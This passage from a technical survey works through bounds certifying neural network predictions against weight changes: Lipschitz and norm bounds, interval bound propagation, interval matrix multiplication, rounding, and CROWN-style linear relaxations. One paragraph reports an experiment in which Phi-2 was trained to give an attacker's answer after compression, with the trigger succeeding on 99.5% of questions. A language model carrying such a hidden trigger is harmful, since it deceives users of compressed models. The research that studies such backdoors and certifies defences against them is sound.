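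Evans and Tanner call these bounds pessimistic because they take the worst case separately at each layer. Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons that each add the same two inputs, and the predicted class has weights (1, 0) on these neurons while a competing class has (0, 1). Changes in earlier layers always move the two neurons equally, so the gap between the two classes' scores never changes. But the formula multiplies a row sum of 2 by a row difference of 2, which allows the gap to change by up to four times the error that enters the layer. Tsai and colleagues call their analysis tight because some networks reach the worst case, for example when the rows of each later layer have equal sums and the weights have suitable signs. Both descriptions are fair, but trained networks are unlikely to meet those conditions.

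Tsai and colleagues mainly used the bound for training. They added two penalties to the usual classification loss, one on the largest margin change the bound allows and one on the sum of the layers' norms. They then attacked four-layer MNIST classifiers by adjusting the weights in 200 small steps to increase the loss, keeping each weight within a set distance of its trained value. With the best mix of penalties, the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength was about twice that of an ordinarily trained network. When they rounded the weights to two bits, accuracy fell about a third as much as in the ordinary network.

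The norm penalty's benefit depended on the settings. In a test with only 1,000 training images, the attack changed each weight by up to 0.002. Networks trained with the bound set for changes of 0.01 scored 55.1% without the norm penalty and 61.3% with its best value. With the bound set for changes of 0.05, every penalty value tested slightly lowered the score. These figures measure accuracy under one attack, so they are not certified accuracies.

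### A Lipschitz constant for the weights

Evans and Tanner summarise the effect of all the layers in one number, the Lipschitz constant K. Their Theorem 4.1 measures the changes in the weights and in the logits with a p-norm, which raises the absolute values of the entries to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root. If a weight change of size r moves the logits by at most K × r, the prediction cannot change as long as

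margin > 2^((p−1)/p) × K × r.

The factor at the front relates the norm of a change in the logits to how much that change can close the gap between two classes. With p = 1, the norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the gap closes by at most that sum, so the factor is 1. With p = 2, the factor is the √2 used above. As p grows, the norm approaches the largest single change. Both logits can move by that amount in opposite directions, so the factor approaches 2. Evans and Tanner adapted the theorem from an earlier result about changed inputs. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) includes a version of that earlier result.

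If only the last layer changes, the constant for p = 2 is the length of the hidden vector, and the theorem gives the exact threshold, margin/(√2‖z‖₂). If more layers change, no single constant holds for all weights. A logit contains products such as v₁₂h₂, which quadruple when both factors double, so the output can grow faster than any fixed multiple of the change in weights. The bound therefore needs a constant that holds over a bounded set of weights.

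The layer-by-layer argument can supply one. This time, swap in the altered layers from the output end, so that each altered layer receives known nominal activations while the layers after it have altered weights. For the small network this gives

‖f′ − f‖ ≤ 1.7 × √5 × ‖D₁‖ + √5 × ‖D₂‖.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that K = √(1.7² × 5 + 5), or about 4.41, is large enough for the whole box. Eight changes of 0.1 have a combined length of 0.283, so the margin can fall by at most √2 × 4.41 × 0.283 = 1.76. This certificate is valid but looser than the margin bound of 1.17.

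For large networks, Evans and Tanner estimate K instead of proving a limit on it. For very small weight changes, K is the largest singular value of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. The Jacobian is too big to work with directly, so they use power iteration, which starts from a random direction and repeatedly multiplies it by the Jacobian and its transpose. The estimate settled after about ten rounds.

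Such an estimate can be too low, because power iteration approaches the largest singular value from below and the derivatives describe only the effect of very small changes to the nominal weights. In the small network, the exact Jacobian gives 4.03, less than the proven 4.41. That gap is harmless, but ReLU can make it much larger. Suppose a logit is 100 × ReLU(w) and w = −0.01. The neuron is off, so the derivatives with respect to both weights are zero, and an estimate of zero would lead us to certify the prediction under any weight change. But raising w by 0.1 lifts the logit from 0 to 9. An estimate that is too low can therefore certify an unstable prediction, whereas a proven limit that is too high only leaves some stable predictions uncertified.

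Even with an estimated constant, the bound can be far larger than the real loss of margin. In the pruning test on ResNet18, the image's margin was 2.55. When Evans and Tanner removed 16% of the weights, the margin fell by 1.32, while the bound was 57.77. At 17%, the margin fell by 5.38, and the bound was 72.87. The bound has to cover the worst direction of change across millions of weights, and removing the smallest weights is unlikely to change them in that direction.

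### How close the bound comes to the exact answer

Evans and Tanner got results closer to the bound when they altered one layer at a time. They trained a ten-layer linear network, with 32 neurons in each hidden layer, to sort points in the plane into four classes. They then changed the label of one training point and retrained one layer at a time, with a penalty on the size of the weight change. These changes followed a similar pattern from layer to layer as the theorem's minimum, but were always larger, because the point's activations and the required change in the logits did not line up with the directions in which the network was most sensitive.

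Evans and Tanner remark that the bound was much tighter than its worst-case exponential dependence on depth would suggest. This is partly because they computed the constant by multiplying the later matrices together and taking the spectral norm of the product, which can be much smaller than the product of the separate norms. In a linear network with one altered layer, this gives the exact Lipschitz constant. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how loose a product of norms would be, or about changes in all layers at once. They also tested networks with ReLU and with tanh, a smooth activation function, using a single-layer bound each time.

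In the same experiment, they retrained layers 1 to k together. The total change needed to move the point to its new class became smaller as k increased. A short theorem in their paper shows that letting more layers change can never raise this minimum, because any change that uses only some of the layers is still available. The smallest single-layer safe radius is therefore not a safe radius for the whole network.

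For Phi-2, the Lipschitz bound was more conservative than the linearised version of the exact formula, allowing compression to about rank 2,100 instead of 1,900. Neither figure is a certificate, because both rely on derivatives at the nominal weights. In a separate test, Evans and Tanner trained Phi-2 to give an attacker's answer after compression, then compressed one matrix in each of its 32 blocks. At rank 2,000, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of the questions containing its trigger, up from 14% at full rank.

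### Depth and the choice of norm

Products of norms can grow exponentially with depth. If every layer has spectral norm 1.5, a change in the first layer of a ten-layer network can grow by a factor of 1.5⁹, or about 38. In a fifty-layer network, the factor is about 400 million. If every norm equals 1, the factor stays at 1 at any depth, and for sufficiently small changes the total bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of altered layers. Neyshabur and colleagues note that their own result avoids the exponential growth when the spectral norms are close to 1.

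Changes in different layers also compound. If each of fifty layers changes by 1% of its spectral norm, the combined factor is 1.01⁵⁰, so the bound allows an error of 64% of the product of the original norms. With changes of 10%, the factor is about 117. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) proposes measuring the distance between networks with a similar product of relative changes. Its experiments on deep networks found that the loss and the relative change in its gradient grow almost exponentially under weight changes. Some of the growth in the bounds therefore reflects how deep networks behave, and a tighter method could not remove it.

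The choice of norm also strongly affects how loose the bound is. A 100 × 100 matrix that rotates vectors without lengthening them has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 10, and its largest absolute row sum can be as high as 10. Over ten such layers, the product of spectral norms is 1, while the other products can reach 10 billion. But moving every entry of a 100 × 100 matrix by 0.001 can produce a change with spectral norm 0.1, so spectral norms can give loose bounds for a weight box. An analyst can compute several sound bounds and keep the smallest.

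Two sets of weights that give the same outputs can have different bounds. For example, multiplying all the weights into a ReLU neuron by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but doing this to h₂ in the small network raises the product of the spectral norms from 2.25 to about 15.8. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, avoid this problem by comparing products of weights along paths through the network, where the two factors cancel. Their bound is sharper than earlier Lipschitz bounds in the weights. It also covers architectures such as ResNets and U-nets, while the earlier bounds covered only simple feed-forward networks.

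Engineers can also use these bounds to constrain a network during training, because the bounds are explicit formulas in the weights. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade of work on layers with built-in limits on their Lipschitz constants. In a network of such layers, a single forward pass can certify a prediction against changes to the input. When weights change, the same limits bound how much the later layers can amplify the effect, but a certificate must also account for the size of the weight changes and of the incoming activations. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* points to a use in differentially private training, which requires adding a carefully chosen amount of noise to the weights. Smaller norms usually make the logits smaller, so constraining the norms makes a prediction easier to certify only if the possible drop in the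 margin shrinks by a larger proportion than the margin itself.

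## How are ranges of weights passed through a network?

Norm bounds summarise the error at each layer in a single number. Interval bound propagation (IBP) instead keeps a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, and computes each layer's limits from those of the layer before. It suits a weight box, which gives each weight its own lower and upper limit. If the input is known and the network has one hidden layer, IBP can find the smallest margin exactly. In deeper networks its limits can be very loose, because IBP does not track which neurons rise and fall together.

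### One layer at a time

A neuron adds products of a weight and an activation. Suppose the weight w lies between a and b, and the activation z lies between c and d. For any fixed z, the product wz changes linearly with w, so its extremes occur at a or b. The same argument applies to z. The smallest and largest products are therefore among ac, ad, bc and bd.

Wicker and colleagues use this fact to build a rule for a whole layer. For each neuron, they add up the smallest products and the bias's lower limit to get a lower limit on the pre-activation. They get the upper limit the same way, from the largest products and the bias's upper limit. They then apply the activation function to both limits, which works for any function that never decreases, such as ReLU. A function such as GELU, which dips slightly before it rises, needs an extra check in case its lowest point falls inside the range. Sosnin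 and colleagues use the same rule in Abstract Gradient Training and extend it to the gradients that update the weights.

If every weight in the small network can move by up to 0.1, each hidden pre-activation can move by 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3, since the inputs are 2 and 1. This gives ranges of [0.7, 1.3] for h₁ and [1.7, 2.3] for h₂, and ReLU leaves both unchanged because they are positive. The second logit is the sum of v₂₁h₁ and v₂₂h₂. The first term lies in [0.63, 1.43]. For the second, v₂₂ lies in [−0.6, −0.4], and multiplying its endpoints by those of h₂ gives −1.02, −1.38, −0.68 and −0.92, so the term lies in [−1.38, −0.68]. Adding the two ranges gives [−0.75, 0.75] for the second logit. The same steps give [2.16, 3.96] for the first logit.

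After a ReLU, no activation is negative, so the sign of a weight's limit determines which endpoint of the activation to use. Let A and B be the matrices of lower and upper limits on the weights, and let c and d now be the vectors of lower and upper limits on the activations. Write A⁺ for A with its negative entries set to zero and A⁻ for A with its positive entries set to zero, and likewise for B. Leaving out the biases, the limits on the pre-activations are

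lower = A⁺c + A⁻d and upper = B⁺d + B⁻c.

This takes four ordinary matrix products. In *Efficient implementation of interval matrix multiplication*, Nguyen (2010) derives the formula for any two interval matrices where one is non-negative, and notes that the result is exact apart from rounding errors.

### Faster multiplication of interval matrices

The shortcut does not apply when both factors can be negative, which can happen when the activation function is tanh or the calculation involves gradients. The general rule then requires comparing four products for every pair of entries. This is slow because the computer cannot use its optimised routines for multiplying whole matrices.

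Rump (1999), in *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic*, avoids the comparisons by describing each interval by its midpoint and its radius, which is half its width. If a weight is w₀ ± r and an activation is z₀ ± s, their product lies within

w₀z₀ ± (|w₀|s + r|z₀| + rs).

Replacing the numbers with matrices gives a formula made up entirely of ordinary matrix products. On a parallel computer of the time, multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 interval matrices took 614 seconds with the standard method and 16 seconds with Rump's. Using four processors cut Rump's time to under 5 seconds but did not speed up the standard method.

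In exchange, the ranges become wider. In the small network, v₁₂ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and h₂ in [1.7, 2.3], so their product lies in [1.53, 2.53], which has midpoint 2.03 and radius 0.5. Rump's formula centres its interval on 1 × 2 = 2, so the radius must be 0.53 to include 2.53. The resulting interval, [1.47, 2.53], is 6% wider than necessary.

Rump proves that the computed radius is never more than 1.5 times the exact one, and that the same limit holds for every entry of a matrix product. Nguyen illustrates the worst case with [0, 2] × [0, 4], where the exact answer is [0, 8] but the formula gives [−4, 8]. The overestimate is much smaller for narrow intervals that stay away from zero. If neither radius is more than 10% of its midpoint, the result is at most 5% too wide.

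The excess can build up over many operations. Rump compared the two methods on several larger calculations and concluded that the factor of 1.5 does not generally compound. The ratio was usually close to 1, but it reached 1.82 for a function that sums 100 products of 99 intervals each. A deep network also multiplies intervals repeatedly, so the limit of 1.5 for a single layer does not apply to the whole network.

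Nguyen's own method splits one matrix into a part centred on zero and a part whose intervals do not cross zero, and multiplies each part separately. This compromise takes nine matrix products and gives intervals at most 1.18 times too wide. If the inputs are non-negative, as pixel values usually are, the forward pass of a ReLU network needs no such compromise, because the exact formula takes only four products.

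Sosnin and colleagues estimate that using IBP to check a prediction against every network in a weight box takes roughly four times as much computation as running one network. Wicker and colleagues show that the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of hidden layers and to the size of the largest weight matrix.

### Two ways to compare the classes

The simplest way to certify a prediction is to compare the ranges of the logits. In the small network, the first logit is at least 2.16 and the second is at most 0.75, so the margin is at least 1.41.

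Wicker and colleagues get a better bound by stopping at the last hidden layer. They subtract the two output rows first, then multiply the result by the hidden values. In the small network, both v₁₁ and v₂₁ lie in [0.9, 1.1], so their difference lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. The difference v₁₂ − v₂₂ lies in [1.3, 1.7]. The smallest possible margin is therefore

−0.2 × 1.3 + 1.3 × 1.7 = 1.95.

The separate comparison again uses two values of h₁ at once, 0.7 in the first logit and 1.3 in the second. The first logit's weight on h₁ is 0.9 in this case, so the mismatch accounts for 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, the whole difference between 1.95 and 1.41.

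If every weight can move by up to e and the hidden values stay positive, the separate comparison guarantees a margin of 3 − 16.5e + 6e², and the direct method guarantees 3 − 10.5e. Using Rump's multiplication in the last layer lowers both guaranteed margins.

| Comparison | Multiplication | Guaranteed margin for changes of 0.1 | Largest certifiable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate logits | Midpoint and radius | 1.23 | 0.163 |
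| Separate logits | Exact endpoints | 1.41 | 0.196 |
| Direct margin | Midpoint and radius | 1.83 | 0.227 |
| Direct margin | Exact endpoints | 1.95 | 0.286 |

The third row gives the same figures as Tsai and colleagues' norm bound.

Wicker and colleagues describe the improvement from the direct method as slight, but here it raises the largest certifiable change by almost half. The benefit may be smaller in deep networks, where most of the looseness in the bounds can arise before the last layer. The direct method needs a separate calculation for each rival class, but these calculations involve only the last layer, so they add little to the total computation.

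### Why the direct method is exact with one hidden layer

The figure of 1.95 is the true minimum for the small network. More generally, the direct method with exact endpoints finds the smallest margin when the input is known, the weights lie in a box, and the network has one hidden layer in which no two connections share a weight.

As with a single altered layer, the reachable pre-activations of the hidden neurons fill a box exactly, because the inputs are known and each neuron has its own weights. ReLU acts on each neuron separately and continuously, so their reachable outputs also fill a box.

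Now consider the gap between the predicted class c and a rival class j. Write dᵢ for the difference between their weights on hidden value hᵢ, and β for the difference between their biases. The gap is

d₁h₁ + d₂h₂ + … + dₙhₙ + β.

The differences dᵢ can vary independently of one another and of the hidden values, and so can β. Each dᵢ and each hᵢ appears in only one term. Every term can therefore reach its minimum in the same network, so the smallest gap is the sum of these minimums. IBP computes exactly this sum. The smallest margin is the smallest of these gaps over all rival classes.

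The proof also shows how to construct the worst network. In the small network with changes of 0.1, its first-layer rows are (1.1, −0.9) and (0.4, 0.9), which give h₁ = 1.3 and h₂ = 1.7. Its last-layer rows are (0.9, 0.9) and (1.1, −0.4), which give logits of 2.7 and 0.75 and a margin of 1.95.

In this setting, if the certificate fails, some network in the box ties the classes or changes the prediction. This is consistent with Wurm's hardness result for weight boxes, which relies on shared weights. The argument above fails when weights are shared because the neurons cannot all vary independently.

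### What happens with a second hidden layer

Neurons in the first hidden layer can take any combination of values from their ranges, because the input they share is known. The range of each second-layer neuron is also exact, because every weight and every first-layer activation appears only once in its sum. But second-layer neurons share uncertain inputs, so they can't take every combination of values from their ranges. The calculation loses this information when it passes only the ranges to the next layer.

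Suppose a first-layer neuron has a value between 0.9 and 1.1, and two second-layer neurons each copy it with a fixed weight of 1. The margin between the two classes is the first copy minus the second, plus a bias of 0.1. The copies always cancel, so the margin is always 0.1. IBP gives both copies the range [0.9, 1.1] and their difference the range [−0.2, 0.2]. The lower limit on the margin is then −0.1, so the certificate fails. Bounding the margin directly doesn't help, because the shared value entered the calculation one layer earlier.

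Interval arithmetic has the same weakness in general. *Interval Linear Algebra and Computational Complexity* (2016) explains that if an interval appears twice in a formula, the calculation treats each appearance as a separate interval, which makes the result too wide. *On the Exponentiation of Interval Matrices* (2009) explains that the interval product of two matrices is the smallest box that contains every possible product, but the box also contains matrices that no choice of the two factors can produce. Multiplying again carries these impossible matrices forward.

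Finding the exact ranges can be very hard when the same matrix is applied repeatedly. According to the same paper, no algorithm can compute the tightest box around the third power of an interval matrix in polynomial time unless P = NP, and even approximating that box to a chosen accuracy is NP-hard. This matters for recurrent networks, which apply the same weight matrix at every step.

### Depth, width and the size of the input

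The looseness can grow exponentially with depth, even if the weights are known exactly. Suppose p and q can each vary over [0.9, 1.1]. One layer computes s = p + q and t = p − q + 1. The next computes (s + t − 1)/2 and (s − t + 1)/2, which recovers p and q. All these values are positive, so the ReLUs have no effect. After the first layer, the interval for s is [1.8, 2.2] and the interval for t is [0.8, 1.2]. After the second, the interval for each output is [0.8, 1.2], which is twice as wide as the true range. Each repeat of this pair of layers doubles the computed width again. After six layers, the computed range is [0.2, 1.8], while the true range is still [0.9, 1.1].

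In wide networks, each neuron adds up many uncertain terms. If a layer has 100 inputs that can each vary by ±ρ, and its weights are 0.1 or −0.1, interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a range for each output that extends 10ρ in either direction. After a second such layer, ignoring ReLU, the range extends 100ρ. If the signs are random, the spectral norm of a 100 × 100 matrix of these weights is only about 2, so a norm bound would limit the error in any one neuron to about 20ρ after one layer and 40ρ after two. This is looser than IBP after one layer but tighter from the second layer on.

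Changes in the weights widen the ranges further at every layer. If the 100 inputs are all close to 1, moving each weight by 0.01 can shift a pre-activation by about 1, which is typically about the size of the pre-activation itself when the weights have random signs. In a network with one hidden layer, IBP is exact however wide the ranges are, so if it gives a large possible change, some weights within the allowed ranges do produce that change.

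The possible shift in a first-layer pre-activation also grows with the sum of the absolute input values, so black pixels with a value of zero add nothing. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and if they average 0.5, changing each weight by 0.001 can shift a first-layer pre-activation by about 75. In a network without biases, multiplying every input value by the same factor doesn't by itself make a prediction harder to certify, because it multiplies the nominal values and their ranges by that factor too.

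ReLU can narrow the ranges again. A pre-activation between −3 and 1 becomes an activation between 0 and 1. If the upper limit is negative, the neuron always outputs zero and adds no uncertainty to the next layer. How much the ranges widen from layer to layer therefore depends on the input and weights as well as on the network's size.

When Sosnin and colleagues trained models to predict household electricity use, adding neurons or layers generally loosened the certified limits on the models' error. The weight boxes came from an analysis of training whose results also depend on network size, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loosening came from passing the ranges forward at prediction time.

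### When the input is also uncertain

IBP needs no new rule for uncertain inputs, because the first layer then multiplies two intervals, as the later layers already do. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) passes a set of weights and a region of inputs through the network together. If all the resulting outputs are acceptable, the guarantee covers every network with weights in the set on every input in the region. Certifying a network against backdoor attacks requires such a guarantee, because the attacker corrupts the training data and later adds a trigger to the input.

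The exactness result no longer holds, because neurons in the first hidden layer now share uncertain inputs. Suppose that both inputs of the small network can also vary by 0.1. The hidden ranges widen to [0.50, 1.50] and [1.57, 2.47], and the direct method guarantees a margin of

−0.2 × 1.50 + 1.3 × 1.57 = 1.741.

The true minimum is 1.785. The calculated minimum differs because the calculation uses 2.1 for the first input when finding the largest h₁ and 1.9 when finding the smallest h₂. The difference is small here, but it would carry into any later layers.

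The shape of the input region can loosen the bounds further. IBP needs a separate range for each input value, so Sosnin and colleagues enclose other regions in a box. If the region is a ball of radius r around an image with 784 pixels, the corners of the box are 28r from the centre. The certificate is still sound, but it has to cover many images outside the original region.

### Rounding errors

A computer rounds the results of its calculations, so a computed limit can fall slightly inside the true range. Rump gives an example using arithmetic with only two decimal digits. The product of [1.2, 1.4] and [9.1, 9.3] is [10.92, 13.02]. Rounding each endpoint to the nearest two-digit number would give [11, 13], which excludes some possible products. Rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up gives [10, 14], which is wider but contains every possible product.

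A strict guarantee requires this directed rounding at every step. The four-product formula for ReLU networks needs no extra multiplications, since two of its products contribute only to lower limits and the other two only to upper limits. Rump's form requires computing the product of the midpoints twice, once rounding down and once rounding up. *Numerical Computations and Computer Assisted Proofs of Periodic Orbits* (2016) uses a version of this form with four matrix products in total, for matrices with about 5,000 rows and columns.

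The software has to support directed rounding throughout. *An a posteriori verification method for generalized real-symmetric eigenvalue problems* (2019) notes that, on a distributed computer, this includes both the matrix routines and the step that adds up results from different processors. Rump's limits hold for any order of addition, as long as the computer rounds in the right direction. But *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (2013) notes that the order of operations may affect the validity of some interval results.

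Another approach uses ordinary rounding and widens each range by a proven limit on the error. For a sum of n products, a standard limit is about n times the relative rounding error, multiplied by the sum of the products' absolute values. With 1,000 terms in 32-bit arithmetic, this is about 0.00006 times that sum, if no number is too small to store normally. Rump found that directed rounding gave much tighter error limits, which averaged about 1.2% of the standard ones in random tests with 1,000 terms in 64-bit arithmetic. *Fast Interval Matrix Multiplication* (Rump, 2011) later presented methods that use improved error estimates and hardly ever switch the rounding direction.

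Rounding errors are far too small to matter for the small network, whose guaranteed margin is 1.95, but they become important when the guaranteed margin is close to zero or when they accumulate over many layers. Directed rounding guarantees bounds only on what the network would output in exact arithmetic. In use, the network's outputs also contain rounding errors, so a strict certificate for its actual prediction needs a guaranteed margin large enough to cover them.

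## When do linear relaxations and optimisation solvers give tighter bounds?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) can give loose bounds in deep networks because it computes a separate range for each neuron, even when several neurons depend on the same earlier value. A linear relaxation instead bounds the output with linear formulas in the earlier values, so terms that share a value can cancel before the ranges are substituted.

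Suppose a hidden value h and two weights a and b each lie in [0.9, 1.1], and the margin contains the difference ah − bh. IBP bounds each product between 0.81 and 1.21, so it bounds the difference within ±0.40. Combining the coefficients of h first gives (a − b)h, which lies within ±0.22 because a − b lies within ±0.2 and h is at most 1.1. This bound is exact, since a = 1.1, b = 0.9 and h = 1.1 give 0.22, and swapping a and b gives −0.22. If the rest of the margin is a fixed 0.3, only the second bound certifies the prediction.

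The direct margin method combines coefficients in this way only at the last layer, whereas CROWN does so at every layer, working backwards from the output.

### CROWN with known weights

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN for networks with fixed weights and a varying input. CROWN encloses each ReLU between two lines, so that linear functions of the input bound each output.

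Let y be a neuron's pre-activation, with limits l and u. If l is at least zero, ReLU(y) = y, and if u is at most zero, ReLU(y) = 0. Otherwise

αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 if it is smaller, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, used α = u/(u − l), which makes the two lines parallel. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, CROWN uses tangents and chords of the curve.

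The margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer's activations. To bound it from below, we replace each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and each one that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. This gives a linear function of that layer's pre-activations that never exceeds the margin. Substituting Wz + b for the pre-activations turns it into a linear function of the previous layer's activations, and the same steps apply again. At the input, the bound has the form g·x plus a constant. If each input entry can move by up to ε from its value in x₀, the smallest value of the bound is g·x₀ − ε‖g‖₁ plus the constant.

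The limits l and u come from running the same procedure on each hidden layer in turn, treating it as the output. In a network with m layers of n neurons, the total computation grows as m²n³, while IBP's grows as mn².

CROWN can be looser than IBP, even when the weights are known. Suppose y lies in [−1, 3] and the margin is ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y) + 0.5, which equals |y| + 0.5 and lies in [0.5, 3.5]. IBP gives [0.5, 4.5], because it lets the first ReLU reach 3 while the second reaches 1. CROWN's upper lines for the two ReLUs are 0.75(y + 1) and 0.25(3 − y). With the constant 0.5, they add up to 0.5y + 2, which gives the correct upper limit of 3.5. But its lower lines are y and 0, which give a lower limit of −0.5. Choosing the line that leaves the smallest area at each neuron does not guarantee the best bound on the output. In this example, computing both bounds and keeping the tighter limit at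 each end gives the exact range.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on larger MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, CROWN certified input changes 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin did, but took about twice as long. Certifying an image on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with 2,048 neurons per layer took about a minute on one processor core. An exact solver of the time could need several hours for a network of 300 neurons.

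### What changes when the weights are ranges

The backward pass multiplies coefficients by weights, so if the weights are ranges, the coefficients become ranges too. A coefficient range that is entirely positive or entirely negative still determines which line to use. If the range includes zero, the lower line is needed for weight vectors in the box that make the coefficient positive, and the upper line for those that make it negative.

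*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) extends CROWN to this case by stopping the backward pass at any neuron whose coefficient has an uncertain sign. The following steps give a lower bound on one output.

1. Find limits l and u for every hidden pre-activation that hold for all weights in the box, and enclose each ReLU between two lines.
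2. Multiply the output's coefficients by the ranges of the last layer's weights. This gives each neuron in the last hidden layer a range of coefficients.
3. If a neuron's range is positive, multiply it by the slope of the lower line. If it is negative, multiply it by the slope of the upper line and include that line's constant.
4. If the range includes zero, multiply it by the neuron's output range, [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. Add the result to the bound as a constant and pass nothing further back from that neuron.
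5. Repeat for each earlier layer until only the input remains.

The bound is then the lower limit of

A₀x + A₁(b₁ + β₁) + … + Aₘ(bₘ + βₘ) + R,

computed with interval arithmetic. Here Aₖ holds the coefficient ranges for layer k's pre-activations, A₀ holds those for the input, and bₖ holds the ranges of the biases. Each line has the form slope × (y + β), so β is −l for an upper line and 0 for a lower one. At the output βₘ is zero. R adds up the constants from step 4. An upper bound uses the same steps with the two lines exchanged.

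In the example with a, b and h, the backward pass gives h a coefficient range of [−0.2, 0.2]. This range includes zero, so step 4 multiplies it by [0.9, 1.1] and gets the exact answer of ±0.22.

The small network also has an uncertain sign. When every weight can move by 0.1, the margin's coefficient on h₁ lies in [−0.2, 0.2] and its coefficient on h₂ lies in [1.3, 1.7]. Step 4 multiplies the first range by [0.7, 1.3], which contributes at least −0.26. The second range passes back to the two inputs as [0.52, 1.02] and [1.17, 1.87]. With x = (2, 1), the margin is at least

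−0.26 + 2 × 0.52 + 1.17 = 1.95,

which is the true minimum and matches IBP. The constant −0.26 is essential. As printed, the paper's formula multiplies the concrete bound from step 4 by a slope of zero, which removes the neuron from the calculation. That would give 2.21 here, which is above the true minimum and therefore unsound.

Passing h₁ back to the input as well worsens the bound to 1.55, even though both ReLUs in this network always pass their inputs through unchanged. The calculation uses two values for the same coefficient, −0.2 when multiplying one of h₁'s weights and 0.2 when multiplying the other. IBP avoids this conflict because it works out the range of h₁ first and multiplies it by the coefficient only once.

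The result of multiplying several interval matrices therefore depends on the order in which the multiplications are done. IBP works forwards from the input, while CROWN works backwards from the output. Sosnin and colleagues say this is why neither method is always tighter. Their certification test compares separate logits, and on the small network it guarantees a margin of 1.01 with their version of CROWN and 1.41 with IBP.

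The backward pass has to stop more often when the weights can move further. Suppose two successive layers have 100 inputs each, and every weight is randomly either 0.1 or −0.1. Ignoring the ReLUs, the coefficient that links an output of the second layer to an input of the first is a sum of 100 products, and is typically about 0.1 in size. If every weight can move by 0.01, this coefficient can change by about 0.2 in either direction, so about 95% of the coefficients have an uncertain sign. If every weight can move by only 0.001, about 16% do. CROWN's advantage over IBP is therefore likely to be greatest when the changes are small compared with the weights. Earlier work on rounding errors, where the ranges are usually tiny, had already used linear bounds with interval weights.

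The extension takes at most four times as much computation as ordinary CROWN. It can still take far more than IBP, because the ratio of its computation to IBP's grows in proportion to the number of layers times the number of neurons per layer.

Sosnin and colleagues compared CROWN and IBP on models of different sizes trained to predict household electricity use. They used each method for the forward pass while bounding the effect of altered training data, then measured the average width of the final weight ranges. CROWN gave narrower ranges for deeper models, but IBP could do better for shallow, wide ones. In their other experiments they computed both and kept the tighter limits. The differences in width built up over training, so they are only indirect evidence of how much CROWN would tighten the output bounds for a given weight box.

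### Treating the weights as inputs

The signs are uncertain because the weights appear as ranges in the coefficients. Keeping the weights as variables until the end avoids this. Xu, Shi and colleagues did so in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) with auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that computes linear bounds for PyTorch networks.

The library represents a network as a graph. Some nodes hold starting values, which include the weights as well as the input. The others perform operations such as addition, matrix multiplication or ReLU. For each type of operation, the library has a rule that bounds the result by linear functions of the values going in. Starting at the output, it replaces one operation after another with such a bound. Where a value feeds several operations, it adds up the coefficients before going further back. When only starting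 values remain, the bound has the form

output ≥ A·x + B·θ + d,

where θ again stands for all the weights. A, B and d contain ordinary numbers, so every coefficient has a definite sign. For a known input, the minimum over the weights has a closed form. If the weights can move a distance r from their nominal values θ₀, the smallest value of B·θ is B·θ₀ − r‖B‖₂. If each weight can move by e, it is B·θ₀ − e‖B‖₁.

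The difficulty now lies in the multiplications, because a weight times an activation is not a linear function of the two. McCormick published suitable linear bounds in 1976. If w lies between w_lo and w_hi, and h lies between h_lo and h_hi, then

wh ≥ w_lo·h + h_lo·w − w_lo·h_lo,

wh ≥ w_hi·h + h_hi·w − w_hi·h_hi,

wh ≤ w_lo·h + h_hi·w − w_lo·h_hi,

wh ≤ w_hi·h + h_lo·w − w_hi·h_lo.

Each inequality comes from multiplying two nonnegative quantities. For example, expanding (w − w_lo)(h − h_lo) ≥ 0 gives the first. If either variable is at one of its limits, the inequalities determine the product exactly. Elsewhere, the tighter lower bound is too low by at most a quarter of the product of the two interval widths, and the tighter upper bound is too high by at most the same amount.

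For ah − bh, the first inequality gives ah ≥ 0.9h + 0.9a − 0.81 and the third gives bh ≤ 0.9h + 1.1b − 0.99. Subtracting them gives

ah − bh ≥ 0.9a − 1.1b + 0.18.

The terms in h cancel, and the right-hand side is smallest at a = 0.9 and b = 1.1, where it equals −0.22. This is the exact answer again, but reaching it depends on choosing suitable inequalities. Using the second inequality for ah instead of the first gives a looser bound of −0.26.

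Xu and colleagues used bounds over the weights to train networks, aiming to find weights whose neighbours also perform well. They minimised an upper bound on the loss over all weights within a fixed distance of the current ones, instead of the usual loss. If this bound is close to zero, the training loss is low for every weight vector within that distance. They trained small networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on 1% or 10% of MNIST or of FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images.

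The resulting networks tended to score higher on the full test set than ordinarily trained ones, especially when each training step used a very large batch of examples. Xu and colleagues treat this as some evidence that networks generalise better when small weight changes barely affect the loss, though they could not rule out a side effect of the new training objective. These accuracies were measured only at the final weights, so they are not certified, but the same kind of bound could certify a prediction. The usual classification loss for one input is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the true class. If the loss stays below log 2 (about 0.69) for all weights in the ball, p stays above one half and the prediction stays correct.

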